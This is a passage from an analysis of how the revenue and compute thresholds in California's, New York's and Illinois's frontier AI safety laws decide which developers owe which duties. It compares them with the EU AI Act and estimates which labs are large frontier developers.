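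Total revenue is also a better measure than AI revenue of which developers are "well-resourced", the group California lawmakers had in mind, because a retailer can pay for a safety team out of its grocery sales. It is still a rough measure, since a supermarket with $2 billion in sales and a 2 percent margin earns only $40 million in profit.

For now, total revenue seems the better basis for the threshold. In theory it covers too many companies, but few outside the AI industry train frontier models. Anthropic's spending test would be a useful addition because it covers well-funded developers with hardly any sales. The case for AI-derived revenue would be stronger if training became cheap enough for retailers and banks to build their own frontier models.

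## When a developer crosses the line and who checks

All three laws count revenue from "the preceding calendar year", so a change in revenue can move a developer to another tier only on January 1.

### The calendar-year rule

Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, and releases a frontier model in March 2027. If its monthly revenue rises by the same amount each month of 2027, its total for the year passes $500 million in May, more than seven months before its duties change.

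| Date | What happens | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The lab's 2026 revenue of $100 million starts to count | Basic duties only |
| March 2027 | The lab releases its model | Basic duties only |
| May 2027 | Sales for the year pass $500 million | Basic duties only |
| January 1, 2028 | The lab's 2027 revenue of $3 billion starts to count | Large |
| March 31, 2028 | The extra time for the Illinois audit ends | Large |

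None of these dates depends on how dangerous the model is. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, says model capabilities double every four months, according to a May 2026 Capitol News Illinois report on the Illinois bill carried by the newspaper group CNHI. At that rate, capabilities would double almost twice between May and January.

Even after the lab becomes a large developer, it doesn't have to publish risk summaries for the March model unless it substantially modifies the model. This is because large developers must publish the summaries when they deploy a model, and the lab released this one while it had only the basic duties. However, the lab's safety framework must cover all its frontier models, including the March model.

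Whether a developer can owe a penalty presumably depends on its tier at the time of the violation. If the lab illegally fails to report an incident in October 2027, becoming a large developer in January 2028 shouldn't expose it to a penalty for that failure. But a state could argue that the violation is continuing if the report is still missing in January.

A company near the threshold may not know its tier on January 1, because closing a year's books takes weeks and an audit takes longer. In New York, large developers must file their first registration by January 1, 2027, but whether they count as large depends on their revenue for 2026, which ends the day before. A lab that expects revenue between $480 million and $520 million has to guess its tier or register to be safe.

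Companies whose financial year doesn't match the calendar year have to combine parts of two financial years. Suppose a company reports $420 million for the year to June 2027 and $640 million for the year to June 2028. If it earned $240 million in the first half of 2027 and $290 million in the second, its calendar-year total is $530 million, which is above the threshold. No annual audit covers exactly that period, so an official would have to rely on quarterly or monthly figures. Many US retailers end their financial year around the end of January, and they would need monthly records to subtract that January and add the previous one.

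The laws do not scale up revenue from a partial year either. A lab that opens in October 2027 and earns $150 million by the end of December has $150 million in revenue for 2027, though it is selling at a rate of $600 million a year.

A developer also leaves the upper tier automatically when its annual revenue falls below the threshold. If a lab earns $620 million in 2027 and $430 million in 2028, it counts as large throughout 2028 and has only the basic duties from January 1, 2029. It then no longer has to follow its safety framework, even if its models are more capable than before. It could still be liable under other laws if it left the framework on its website but stopped following it without saying so.

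### Mid-year acquisitions

An acquisition might change a developer's tier on any day of the year. Suppose a software company with $8 billion in 2027 revenue buys a lab with $60 million, and the sale closes on July 1, 2028. The buyer now controls the lab, which makes it an affiliate. If the buyer's 2027 revenue counts at once, the lab becomes a large developer that day. If only the revenue of companies that were affiliates during 2027 counts, the lab has only the basic duties until January 1, 2029.

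None of the three legislatures addressed this. The wording slightly favors counting the buyer's revenue at once, because an affiliate is a person "controlling" the developer, in the present tense, and only the revenue has to come from the previous year. Counting it at once also fits California's aim of reaching well-resourced developers, since the lab has a rich parent from July 1. The federal Small Business Administration explicitly takes this approach when one firm buys another, adding their receipts together for the whole measuring period, including the time before the purchase.

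The lab could object that it and its affiliates "collectively had" no such revenue in 2027, because they weren't yet a group. On that reading, someone would then have to decide in January 2029 whether the buyer's revenue from before the sale counts. If the buyer earns a steady $700 million a year and the lab earns $60 million, the total would be $760 million with the buyer's revenue for all of 2028, but only $410 million with its revenue from July onward.

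The same reasoning applies when a parent sells a lab. If only current affiliates count, the parent's revenue drops out on the day of the sale, and the lab may leave the upper tier mid-year. The Small Business Administration also excludes the receipts of former affiliates.

### Grace periods

Illinois is the only one of the three states that gives a newly large developer extra time, and only for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly gave a developer 90 days from the day it "first qualifies" as large, and no developer needs an audit before 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the provision the same way. A developer that becomes large on January 1, 2028, therefore has until March 31 for the audit, but it needs a published safety framework on January 1.

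The duty is to "annually retain" an auditor. The lab apparently has to hire one by March 31, and the act sets no date for finishing the audit. A developer that drops below the threshold and later returns doesn't get another 90 days, because of the word "first".

Developers that have been large since 2027 don't get the extra 90 days, but they benefit from the general delay in Illinois. According to CNHI, senators there moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028 in amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

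California and New York give no grace period to a developer that newly crosses the threshold. A lab expecting $3 billion in revenue can prepare by writing its framework in the autumn, but one that ends up just above $500 million may learn which tier it is in only after its duties have begun. If it registers in New York 30 days late, the fine of $1,000 a day comes to at most $30,000, and the regulator can impose it only after notice and a hearing. The larger civil penalties could also apply if the lab has no framework.

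### Inflation and growth

None of the three legislatures adjusted the $500 million figure for inflation. California does adjust the revenue threshold in its privacy act, and has raised it from $25 million to $26.625 million. The same 6.5 percent increase would raise $500 million to $532.5 million.

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told Capitol News Illinois that, with AI growing so fast, $500 million in revenue "is actually not that much money". He expects the threshold to cover more companies as the industry expands, including some that lawmakers did not have in mind.

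He is probably right about the numbers, but an inflation clause would hardly help. At 3 percent a year, the threshold would rise to about $580 million in five years. A lab that starts with $50 million in annual revenue and doubles it every year would reach $1.6 billion in the same time.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to single out the few biggest companies has to rise as the industry grows. One meant to identify companies that can afford the duties doesn't, because a lab with $500 million can pay for a safety team however many others have as much. California's lawmakers described the second aim. Kudon also objected that audits are expensive for start-ups with few or no lawyers, but Illinois requires audits only from large frontier developers, and a start-up with no lawyers is unlikely to qualify as one unless it has a rich affiliate.

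The revenue threshold can change only through new legislation. New York's regulator may recommend updates in a yearly report from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency agency may do so from January 2029. California reviews its definitions every year.

### Self-classification

Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish their revenue. None of the three states has an official who assigns developers to tiers, so developers classify themselves. The first step in Morrison Foerster's checklist for Illinois is for developers to determine whether they qualify as a frontier developer or a large frontier developer.

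A developer that decides it is below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. The statutes don't provide a form for claiming that status or require the developer to keep a record of its calculation. This makes a mistake or dishonesty hard to notice, because the evidence is mostly an absence of filings.

Even small frontier developers must publish transparency reports, so officials could start by checking developers whose reports lack the risk summaries and who don't appear on New York's or Illinois's list of registered developers. Those developers are in effect claiming to be below the threshold. This method could miss a developer that uses its model only internally, because it may publish no report at all.

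Press reports can also prompt an inquiry, but they usually give annualized revenue. Suppose a lab's monthly sales rise evenly from about $4 million in January to $50 million in December. Its annualized revenue in December is $600 million, but its revenue for the calendar year is $325 million. A newspaper could accurately report $600 million even though the lab is well below the line.

### New York's registration system

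New York's registration portal is for developers that accept that they are large. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what they must disclose about ownership in their disclosure statements. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list anyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did at any time in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only holders of 50 percent or more.

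The statement need not include revenue unless DIGIT asks for it, but the ownership list could help an official check which companies' revenue to add together. For example, the list would show a parent's 30 percent stake in a private lab, and the official could then ask whether the parent has control. But the list names only owners, so it would not show the other companies that an owner controls. For a publicly traded developer, it would also omit a founder who controls the company with less than half of its shares.

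The list's biggest weakness as a check on the threshold is that only large developers file it. Ownership matters most in cases like a private lab with $60 million in sales whose undisclosed parent has $900 million. If that lab wrongly treats itself as small, DIGIT never receives its list.

DIGIT might be able to fix this by regulation. The New York State Legislature authorized it to adopt rules to implement the act and to consider additional reporting requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency". A short yearly certificate of group revenue from every frontier developer would arguably qualify. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the act, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act still doesn't specify how to verify revenue.

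Registered developers must renew their statements early if the information in them materially changes or ownership of the model changes. Buying a registered lab would normally require a new filing because it changes the list of owners. The daily fine also applies to a developer that fails to correct false information.

DIGIT is still small and had only just made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). A new research center at SUNY Binghamton will help it review safety frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), but that work requires different skills from checking a company's accounts. Chip Dispatch also reports that a state spokesperson declined to give specifics on how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

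DIGIT is well placed to check developers' finances because it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Jones Walker notes that the department also has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. The attorney general's new unit for AI cases can sue a developer that fails to publish a required framework. EconoTimes reported in November that Cristy Phillips had been designated to lead the unit and that it was still hiring. New York's general law on repeated illegality in business lets the attorney general subpoena records, so the unit wouldn't have to rely on what a developer chose to file.

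A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would also give state regulators more authority to scrutinize model development and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Checking a claim in California and Illinois

California does not register large developers, so they file no statement of revenue or ownership with the state. Testing a developer's claim that its revenue is below the threshold falls mainly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the civil penalty.

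SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general the power to inspect a developer's accounts, but California's general investigation law probably does. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code let the head of a state department investigate suspected violations within the department's jurisdiction and subpoena accounts and other records. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice and regularly uses these powers against businesses. The attorney general can investigate before any lawsuit is filed, so a credible press report might be enough to start an investigation.

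In court, the attorney general would have to prove that the developer had enough revenue to count as large. The records that show this may belong to an affiliate. If that affiliate is a private company abroad, a California subpoena may not reach it directly, in which case the state would have to seek the figures through the developer or a foreign court.

Illinois divides the work between its emergency management agency, which receives the disclosure statements, and its attorney general, who brings the lawsuits. The agency can decide what information the statements must contain, so it could ask registered developers for their revenue. The Illinois General Assembly gave neither an express power to demand financial accounts from a developer that says it is too small to register. The attorney general could obtain them through discovery after filing a lawsuit, but would need some evidence to file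 one.

The Illinois audit wouldn't catch a developer that falsely claims to be small, because that developer wouldn't hire an auditor. An employee might expose the claim, since safety staff can report violations of the act through the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. But the people who know a group's revenue are more likely to work in finance, and the act's ban on retaliation doesn't cover them.

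## How the revenue threshold combines with the compute threshold

A company that meets the compute condition has the basic duties, and the heaviest duties apply only if it also meets the revenue condition. A company that doesn't meet the compute condition has none of these duties, however much it earns.

| | Group revenue of $500 million or less | Group revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties |
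| At least one model above 10^26 operations | Basic duties: a short transparency report for each new frontier model, incident reports, no false statements about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, whistleblower protection | The basic duties, plus a safety framework and risk summaries, registration in New York and Illinois, and an audit in Illinois, with civil penalties for violations |

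Revenue makes a difference only in the bottom row. The companies in a group count their revenue together but not their computing, so one of them has to meet the compute condition alone.

The two conditions also differ in timing. A company that already has enough revenue becomes large on the day it starts a big enough training run, but one that already has the model can become large only on January 1. Because California's compute condition also covers past training, a lab that trained a frontier model in 2026 and only smaller ones afterward can still move between the tiers each January if its revenue crosses the threshold.

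California's definition of a frontier developer includes a person who "intends to use" enough computing power. A lab that starts a training run it expects to take 1.2 × 10^26 operations is therefore probably a frontier developer while the run is going. If it abandons the run after 5 × 10^25 operations, it has neither a frontier model nor a plan to train one, and the sensible reading is that it is no longer a frontier developer.

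### Counting the operations

Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model toward those that scored well. Under the state laws, the compute from all these stages counts toward the threshold. If pretraining takes 7 × 10^25 operations and the later stages take 4 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model even though neither figure exceeds the threshold alone.

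A standard rule of thumb for estimating the pretraining figure is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Roughly two of the six operations are for making a prediction and four are for learning from the error. A model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token and trains on 39 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3.9 × 10^13) = 7 × 10^25 operations.

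Reinforcement learning is harder to count because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, most of which the developer may throw away. Suppose the same model generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts at two operations per parameter per token, which takes 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer then trains the model on the most useful 5.6 trillion tokens, which takes another 1 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if everything counts, but 8 × 10^25, below the threshold, if only the steps that adjust the model count.

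The California Legislature included "computing for" reinforcement learning, which suggests that all of that computing counts, including what the model uses to generate attempts, since reinforcement learning can't be done without them. Computing for experiments on other, smaller models, for safety tests and for serving customers seems to fall outside the count, because none of it trains the model in question.

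A series of updates can also push a model over the compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each of which continues training from the last and adds 1.5 × 10^25. The totals are 7.5 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26, so the third update is a frontier model even though it added relatively little compute. If the developer had trained each version from scratch, the count would have restarted at zero each time. Outsiders often can't tell from a version number whether a company continued training an earlier model or started over.

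The laws also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips can do about twice as many operations in the same time with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach 10^26 operations on a smaller budget.

### Distilled models

Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training used. The 2026 chapter amendment removed that clause, and California's act never had one.

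Suppose a lab trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and distills it into a smaller model that takes 3 × 10^25. Under the repealed clause, the smaller model would have counted if it met the cost test. Now its status depends on whether the large model's operations are added to its total. California's rule adds earlier computing when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". If the lab makes the small model by removing parts of the large one and training the rest, it has modified the large one, and the whole 4 × 10^26 should count. If it starts a new model and trains it on the large model's answers, it hasn't modified the large one, and the small model is probably below the compute threshold.

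The deletion in New York gives that reading some support, since lawmakers there had shown that they knew how to cover distilled models. But they replaced the whole article with text close to California's, and there is little sign that they considered distillation separately.

It is also unclear whether the computing the large model uses to write the answers counts toward the small model's total. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the computing that counts toward the Act's threshold, but California's rule does not mention it. A state could argue that writing training data is part of training the small model, but this argument is less natural than it is for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

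The distilled model doesn't change the example lab's tier, because the lab's large model already makes it a frontier developer. A different company that trained a small model on the lab's published answers would probably have no duties, even with billions in revenue.

### Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model

Suppose an insurer with $3 billion in revenue downloads a model that another company trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. It then fine-tunes the model on its own claims records, using 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.05 percent of the original compute. Whether this makes the insurer a frontier developer depends on how two California definitions interact. If it does, the insurer's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, which needs a safety framework and, in Illinois, an auditor each year.

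The definition of a frontier model includes compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning, even if different companies did them. The insurer's version has a total slightly above 4 × 10^26, so it is clearly a frontier model.

Whether a person is a frontier developer depends instead on the amount of computing the person "has used, or intends to use". That amount must be one that "would meet the technical specifications" of a frontier model. The insurer used 2 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

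A state that wanted to cover the insurer would point to the words "technical specifications", which refer to the whole subdivision that defines a frontier model, including the paragraph that adds the compute for later changes to that of the original training run. On this reading, the original developer's 4 × 10^26 operations count as the insurer's. The state could add that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the company that does it should be responsible for the result, and that courts must construe the act liberally.

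The insurer would reply that the paragraph explains how to measure a model, and that a person must still have "used" the computing. Nobody would ordinarily say that an insurer used computing that another company ran a year earlier. The insurer would also argue that the state's reading makes the words "has used" redundant, since anyone who trained a frontier model would satisfy them. That argument is good but not quite complete, because the clause also covers runs that are still under way, through the phrase "intends to use".

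California's preference for tests that a company can apply before it starts training also favors the insurer. An insurer knows how much computing it will use itself, but it may be unable to find out how much the original developer used, because many developers don't publish the figure.

The insurer's reading is the better one in California, and the insurer would probably win in Illinois too, despite that state's looser definition.

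The insurer's reading gives a stranger result when two unrelated companies each do a large share of the training. Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and another company applies reinforcement learning that takes 5 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, yet neither company used more than 10^26. Under this reading, California would have a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody would have to report an accident with it. The state's reading looks much stronger here than in the insurer's case, because the second company's work took the model over the threshold. A court could try to separate the cases by the amount of training, but the text gives no cutoff.

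### Frontier models below the line

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the compute threshold. He made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by limiting pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these Claude models include some that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

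The figure is close to the one the statutes call for. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes a later clarification on Twitter that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It is less clear how Anthropic counts a model that continues from an earlier one. The state laws would add the earlier model's operations to the total.

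The disclosure would take Anthropic out of the upper tier only if all its models were below the compute threshold, and "most" implies that some are not. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. One such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, and Anthropic's revenue then puts it in the upper tier.

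How much of a frontier developer's work the law covers depends on which of its models are frontier models, because nearly all the duties apply only to those. The table lists what California requires of a developer with $10 billion in revenue for each of two models, one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and the other with 8 × 10^25.

| California rule | Model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Model with 8 × 10^25 operations |
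|---|---|---|
| Safety framework must cover it | Yes | No |
| Transparency report with risk summaries at release | Yes | No |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged but not required |
| No materially false statements about its catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Safety staff can report its dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |

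The last row differs because the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk in two ways. In the chapter on frontier AI, the term means a risk from a frontier model, while in the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code it means a risk from any foundation model. An employee of this developer could therefore warn the attorney general about the smaller model with the law's protection, though the company had no duty to assess that model or to report an accident with it.

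If the smaller model is newer and built with better methods, it may well be the more capable one. The developer can voluntarily include it in its framework, and many would, but it is doubtful whether the state could enforce that promise. A large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, but the act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, which under the act come only from frontier models. A court could rule either way, and a cautious company might keep such promises out of its framework.

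Kaplan's statement also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check the compute threshold. He wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit precision, three times the threshold, and now thinks that several of them were below it. Someone relying on the earlier guess would have expected a transparency report that the law didn't require. Revenue is often secret too, but auditors check it every year under common rules, and there is no comparable audit of training compute.

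California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model current, and a compute threshold that excludes models with record performance is out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favored training compute only as a first filter, which is most useful if it errs toward including too many models, but SB 53 makes every duty depend on the compute threshold.

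The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces proposals for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". The proposals were published on November 18 after advice from outside experts. The announcement mentions neither threshold. If lawmakers took "all" literally, companies would have to meet the baseline whatever their compute or revenue, though either threshold could still determine which companies faced further requirements.

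### How many models will cross the line

Forecasters expected many more models to cross the threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A separate forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence.

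These are counts of models, not developers. If twenty developers trained 200 models, each would have trained ten on average. A developer's tenth frontier model adds a transparency report but doesn't move the developer to another tier. The number of large frontier developers could therefore stay small while the number of frontier models grew sevenfold.

Both forecasts also predate Kaplan's disclosure and extrapolate from earlier growth in the size of training runs. If outside estimates of training compute were too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, their early numbers will turn out too high. The error may matter less by 2030, because if training runs triple in size every year, an overestimate by a factor of three means that a crossing comes about a year later than forecast.

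Kumar and Manning forecast much slower growth if the threshold rises with the largest training run. With the threshold always set at one-tenth of the largest run so far, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models above it each year through 2028. Most of the projected increase comes from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs grow.

### Which condition does the filtering

When few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, the compute threshold alone excludes almost every company in the world. Most of the remaining companies have high revenue, so the revenue threshold exempts only a handful of well-funded labs with few customers.

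The revenue threshold excludes more developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year, the same run costs about $23 million five years later. Many start-ups can raise $23 million, but few have $500 million in revenue, so more developers would pass the compute threshold without reaching the revenue threshold. If ten developers have frontier models today and eight have revenue above $500 million, the revenue threshold excludes two. If fifty have frontier models later and fifteen are above $500 million, it excludes thirty-five.

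Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Nesov illustrates this with guessed figures. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed since are three times as efficient, a model of the same ability now takes 10^26. That is exactly at the threshold, which a model must exceed to count. One more small improvement would put an equally capable model safely below it. The compute threshold would exclude a company in that position, however high its revenue.

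Reinforcement learning may add to this effect. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Much of the improvement evidently came after pretraining. The statutes count the computing used in these later stages, but not the capability gained from it.

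Both trends can operate at once, and they cause different problems for the test. Cheaper computing brings more developers with capable models and little revenue into the lower tier, while better algorithms let some capable models fall outside both tiers because they no longer need 10^26 operations.

Changing only one threshold would not fix both problems. If a state lowered the revenue threshold to $100 million, some developers would move from the basic duties to the full set, but the law would not cover any new companies. If it lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and kept the revenue threshold at $500 million, companies with smaller models would have the full duties if their revenue was above $500 million and the basic duties otherwise. Only the second change would cover any of the Claude models that Kaplan described, and only those that took more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic's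 federal proposal uses a compute threshold of 10^25, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

### The EU's test without revenue

The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and has no revenue condition, so its duties can apply to a start-up with no customers. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

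The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute used to train it, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. None of the three states gave an official the power to make either kind of exception. In California, for example, a lab can't request an exemption for a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the attorney general can't extend the law to a dangerous model below that threshold.

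Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model, as the insurer did, generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that is about 1.3 × 10^26, far more than the insurer's 2 × 10^23. The one-third figure is indicative, not a strict rule, but a company can apply it in advance if it knows how much computing the original used.

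The table compares the results for five developers, assuming that each offers its model in the EU.

| Developer | Under the three state laws | Under the EU's presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue, model with 3 × 10^25 operations | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Lab with $40 million in revenue, model with 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Company with $5 billion in revenue, largest model 9 × 10^25 | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |
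| Company with $5 billion in revenue, model with 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Insurer with $3 billion in revenue, fine-tuning with 2 × 10^23 | Probably no duties | Probably none as a model provider |

The EU's approach deliberately costs small developers more, because a model's risk doesn't depend on who paid for it. It also avoids accounting questions about affiliates, partner sales and calendar years when deciding which developers have duties. Revenue matters only when the Commission sets a fine. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small company's maximum can be a far larger share of its turnover than a big company's.

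The EU can also learn more easily which models qualify, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. In the American states, a lab that considers itself below the revenue threshold files no such notice. If 10^25 turns out to be the wrong threshold, the Commission can change it by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

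## Which developers fall on each side

No state has published a list of large frontier developers. New York will name the companies that register, but EconoTimes named none in its November report on the open portal. For now, outsiders have to classify developers from audited accounts, press reports of private revenue, and estimates of training compute.

A developer's current tier in California depends on its 2025 revenue. From January 1, its tier in all three states will depend on its 2026 revenue.

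### Companies clearly above the revenue threshold

| Developer | Group revenue in 2025 | Evidence of a training run above 10^26 operations | Likely tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (press reports) | Outside estimates, and its own framework under SB 53 | Large | Very high |
| Anthropic | About $4.5 billion (press reports) | Its own framework under SB 53 | Large | Very high |
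| xAI | About $15 billion from SpaceX alone (press reports) | Outside estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Large | Very high |
| Google | $403 billion (audited, parent company Alphabet) | No published total, but very large computing capacity | Large | High |
| Meta | $201 billion (audited) | Older models fell short, and newer totals are undisclosed | Probably large | Fairly high |
| Amazon | $717 billion (audited) | No published total | Probably large | Medium |
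| Microsoft | $305 billion (from quarterly reports) | An early in-house model probably fell short | Uncertain | Low |

The best evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is their own statements. Two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a document written to comply with the law. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers revise their safety frameworks, Zhu (2026) counted four versions of that document by July 2026. In the document, Anthropic promises to explain any material update within thirty days, which is almost exactly what the statute requires of large developers.

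OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, "our Frontier AI Framework" under California's SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The company was already treating SB 53 as binding before then. After a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating the law with a new coding model, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

A published framework doesn't prove that a company is above the revenue threshold, since a cautious company could write one before it had to. OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary under the EU's code of practice, so it covers some models below California's compute threshold. But a company that thinks it has no legal duty has little reason to tell a state that a document fulfills one.

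xAI is the only one of the seven companies that would probably have been below the $500 million line in 2025 on AI revenue alone, so it matters whether the revenue of other companies in its group counts. Its AI business reportedly earned $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests less than $500 million for the year. The social network X, which merged with xAI that March, earned more than $2 billion a year, and SpaceX earned far more.

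The other four have revenues hundreds of times the threshold, so only their compute is in question. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. In 2025 it described a bigger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters per token and about 30 trillion training tokens. The standard rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 5.2 × 10^25, about half the compute threshold. Meta has likely done a larger training run since then, judging by its heavy spending on computing.

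Microsoft's status is the least certain of the seven because much of the AI it sells comes from OpenAI, and licensing those models doesn't make it a frontier developer. Microsoft also trains its own models, and said in 2025 that it had used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train MAI-1-preview. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that cluster would need more than six months to reach 10^26 operations. MAI-1-preview probably fell short, but a later model may have reached that total. Amazon also sells other companies' models alongside its own, and it has not published training compute totals.

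A voluntary safety policy is weak evidence that a company is covered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, including all seven in the table. Two of the others, Cohere and Magic, were start-ups with revenue far below $500 million.

### Labs with more capital than revenue

The next nine developers are harder to place. The table uses the latest reasonably well-documented figures, some of which are more than a year old.

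| Developer | Capital | Revenue | Likely tier now | What it lacks for the upper tier | Confidence that it isn't large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion raised by April 2025 | None known | No duties or basic duties | Revenue, and perhaps a frontier model | High |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About $2 billion raised by July 2025 | Not published | No duties or basic duties | Revenue, and perhaps a frontier model | High |
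| Reflection AI | About $2 billion raised by October 2025 | Not published | No duties or basic duties | Revenue, and perhaps a frontier model | High |
| Mistral | About €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | About $400 million annualized in early 2026 | No duties | A frontier model, and revenue until January 2027 | High for 2026, medium for 2027 |
| Cohere | About $1.6 billion raised by September 2025 | About $240 million annualized at the end of 2025 | No duties | Both | High |
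| DeepSeek | No known outside investors through 2025 | Less than $205 million a year in early 2025 | No duties | A frontier model, and revenue unless its sister hedge fund counts | Fairly high |
| Moonshot | About $1.4 billion in cash at the end of 2025 | Not published | No duties | Both | Fairly high |
| Z.ai | About $560 million raised in its January 2026 share listing | About $100 million in 2025 | No duties | Both | High |
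| Alibaba | Listed company | About $137 billion in the year to March 2025 | No duties | A frontier model | Medium |

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a developer with capital but no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, with nothing sold before then. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so the company's $3 billion in capital would pay for 21 of them.

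*SB 53 FAQs*, written when the bill's revenue threshold was still $100 million, gives a lower estimate of "the high tens of millions of dollars" for such a run. It also cites the valuations of OpenAI ($300 billion) and xAI (as much as $200 billion) to show that the bill covered only well-resourced companies. Safe Superintelligence is also well-resourced when judged by valuation, but the law's threshold is based on revenue.

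Whether a developer has any duties depends on compute. Tran (2025) points out in *Governing Frontier AI* that the basic duties apply even before a developer earns revenue. But the transparency report is due only at deployment, so if Safe Superintelligence trained a frontier model and kept it inside the company, the public might never learn that it had crossed the compute threshold.

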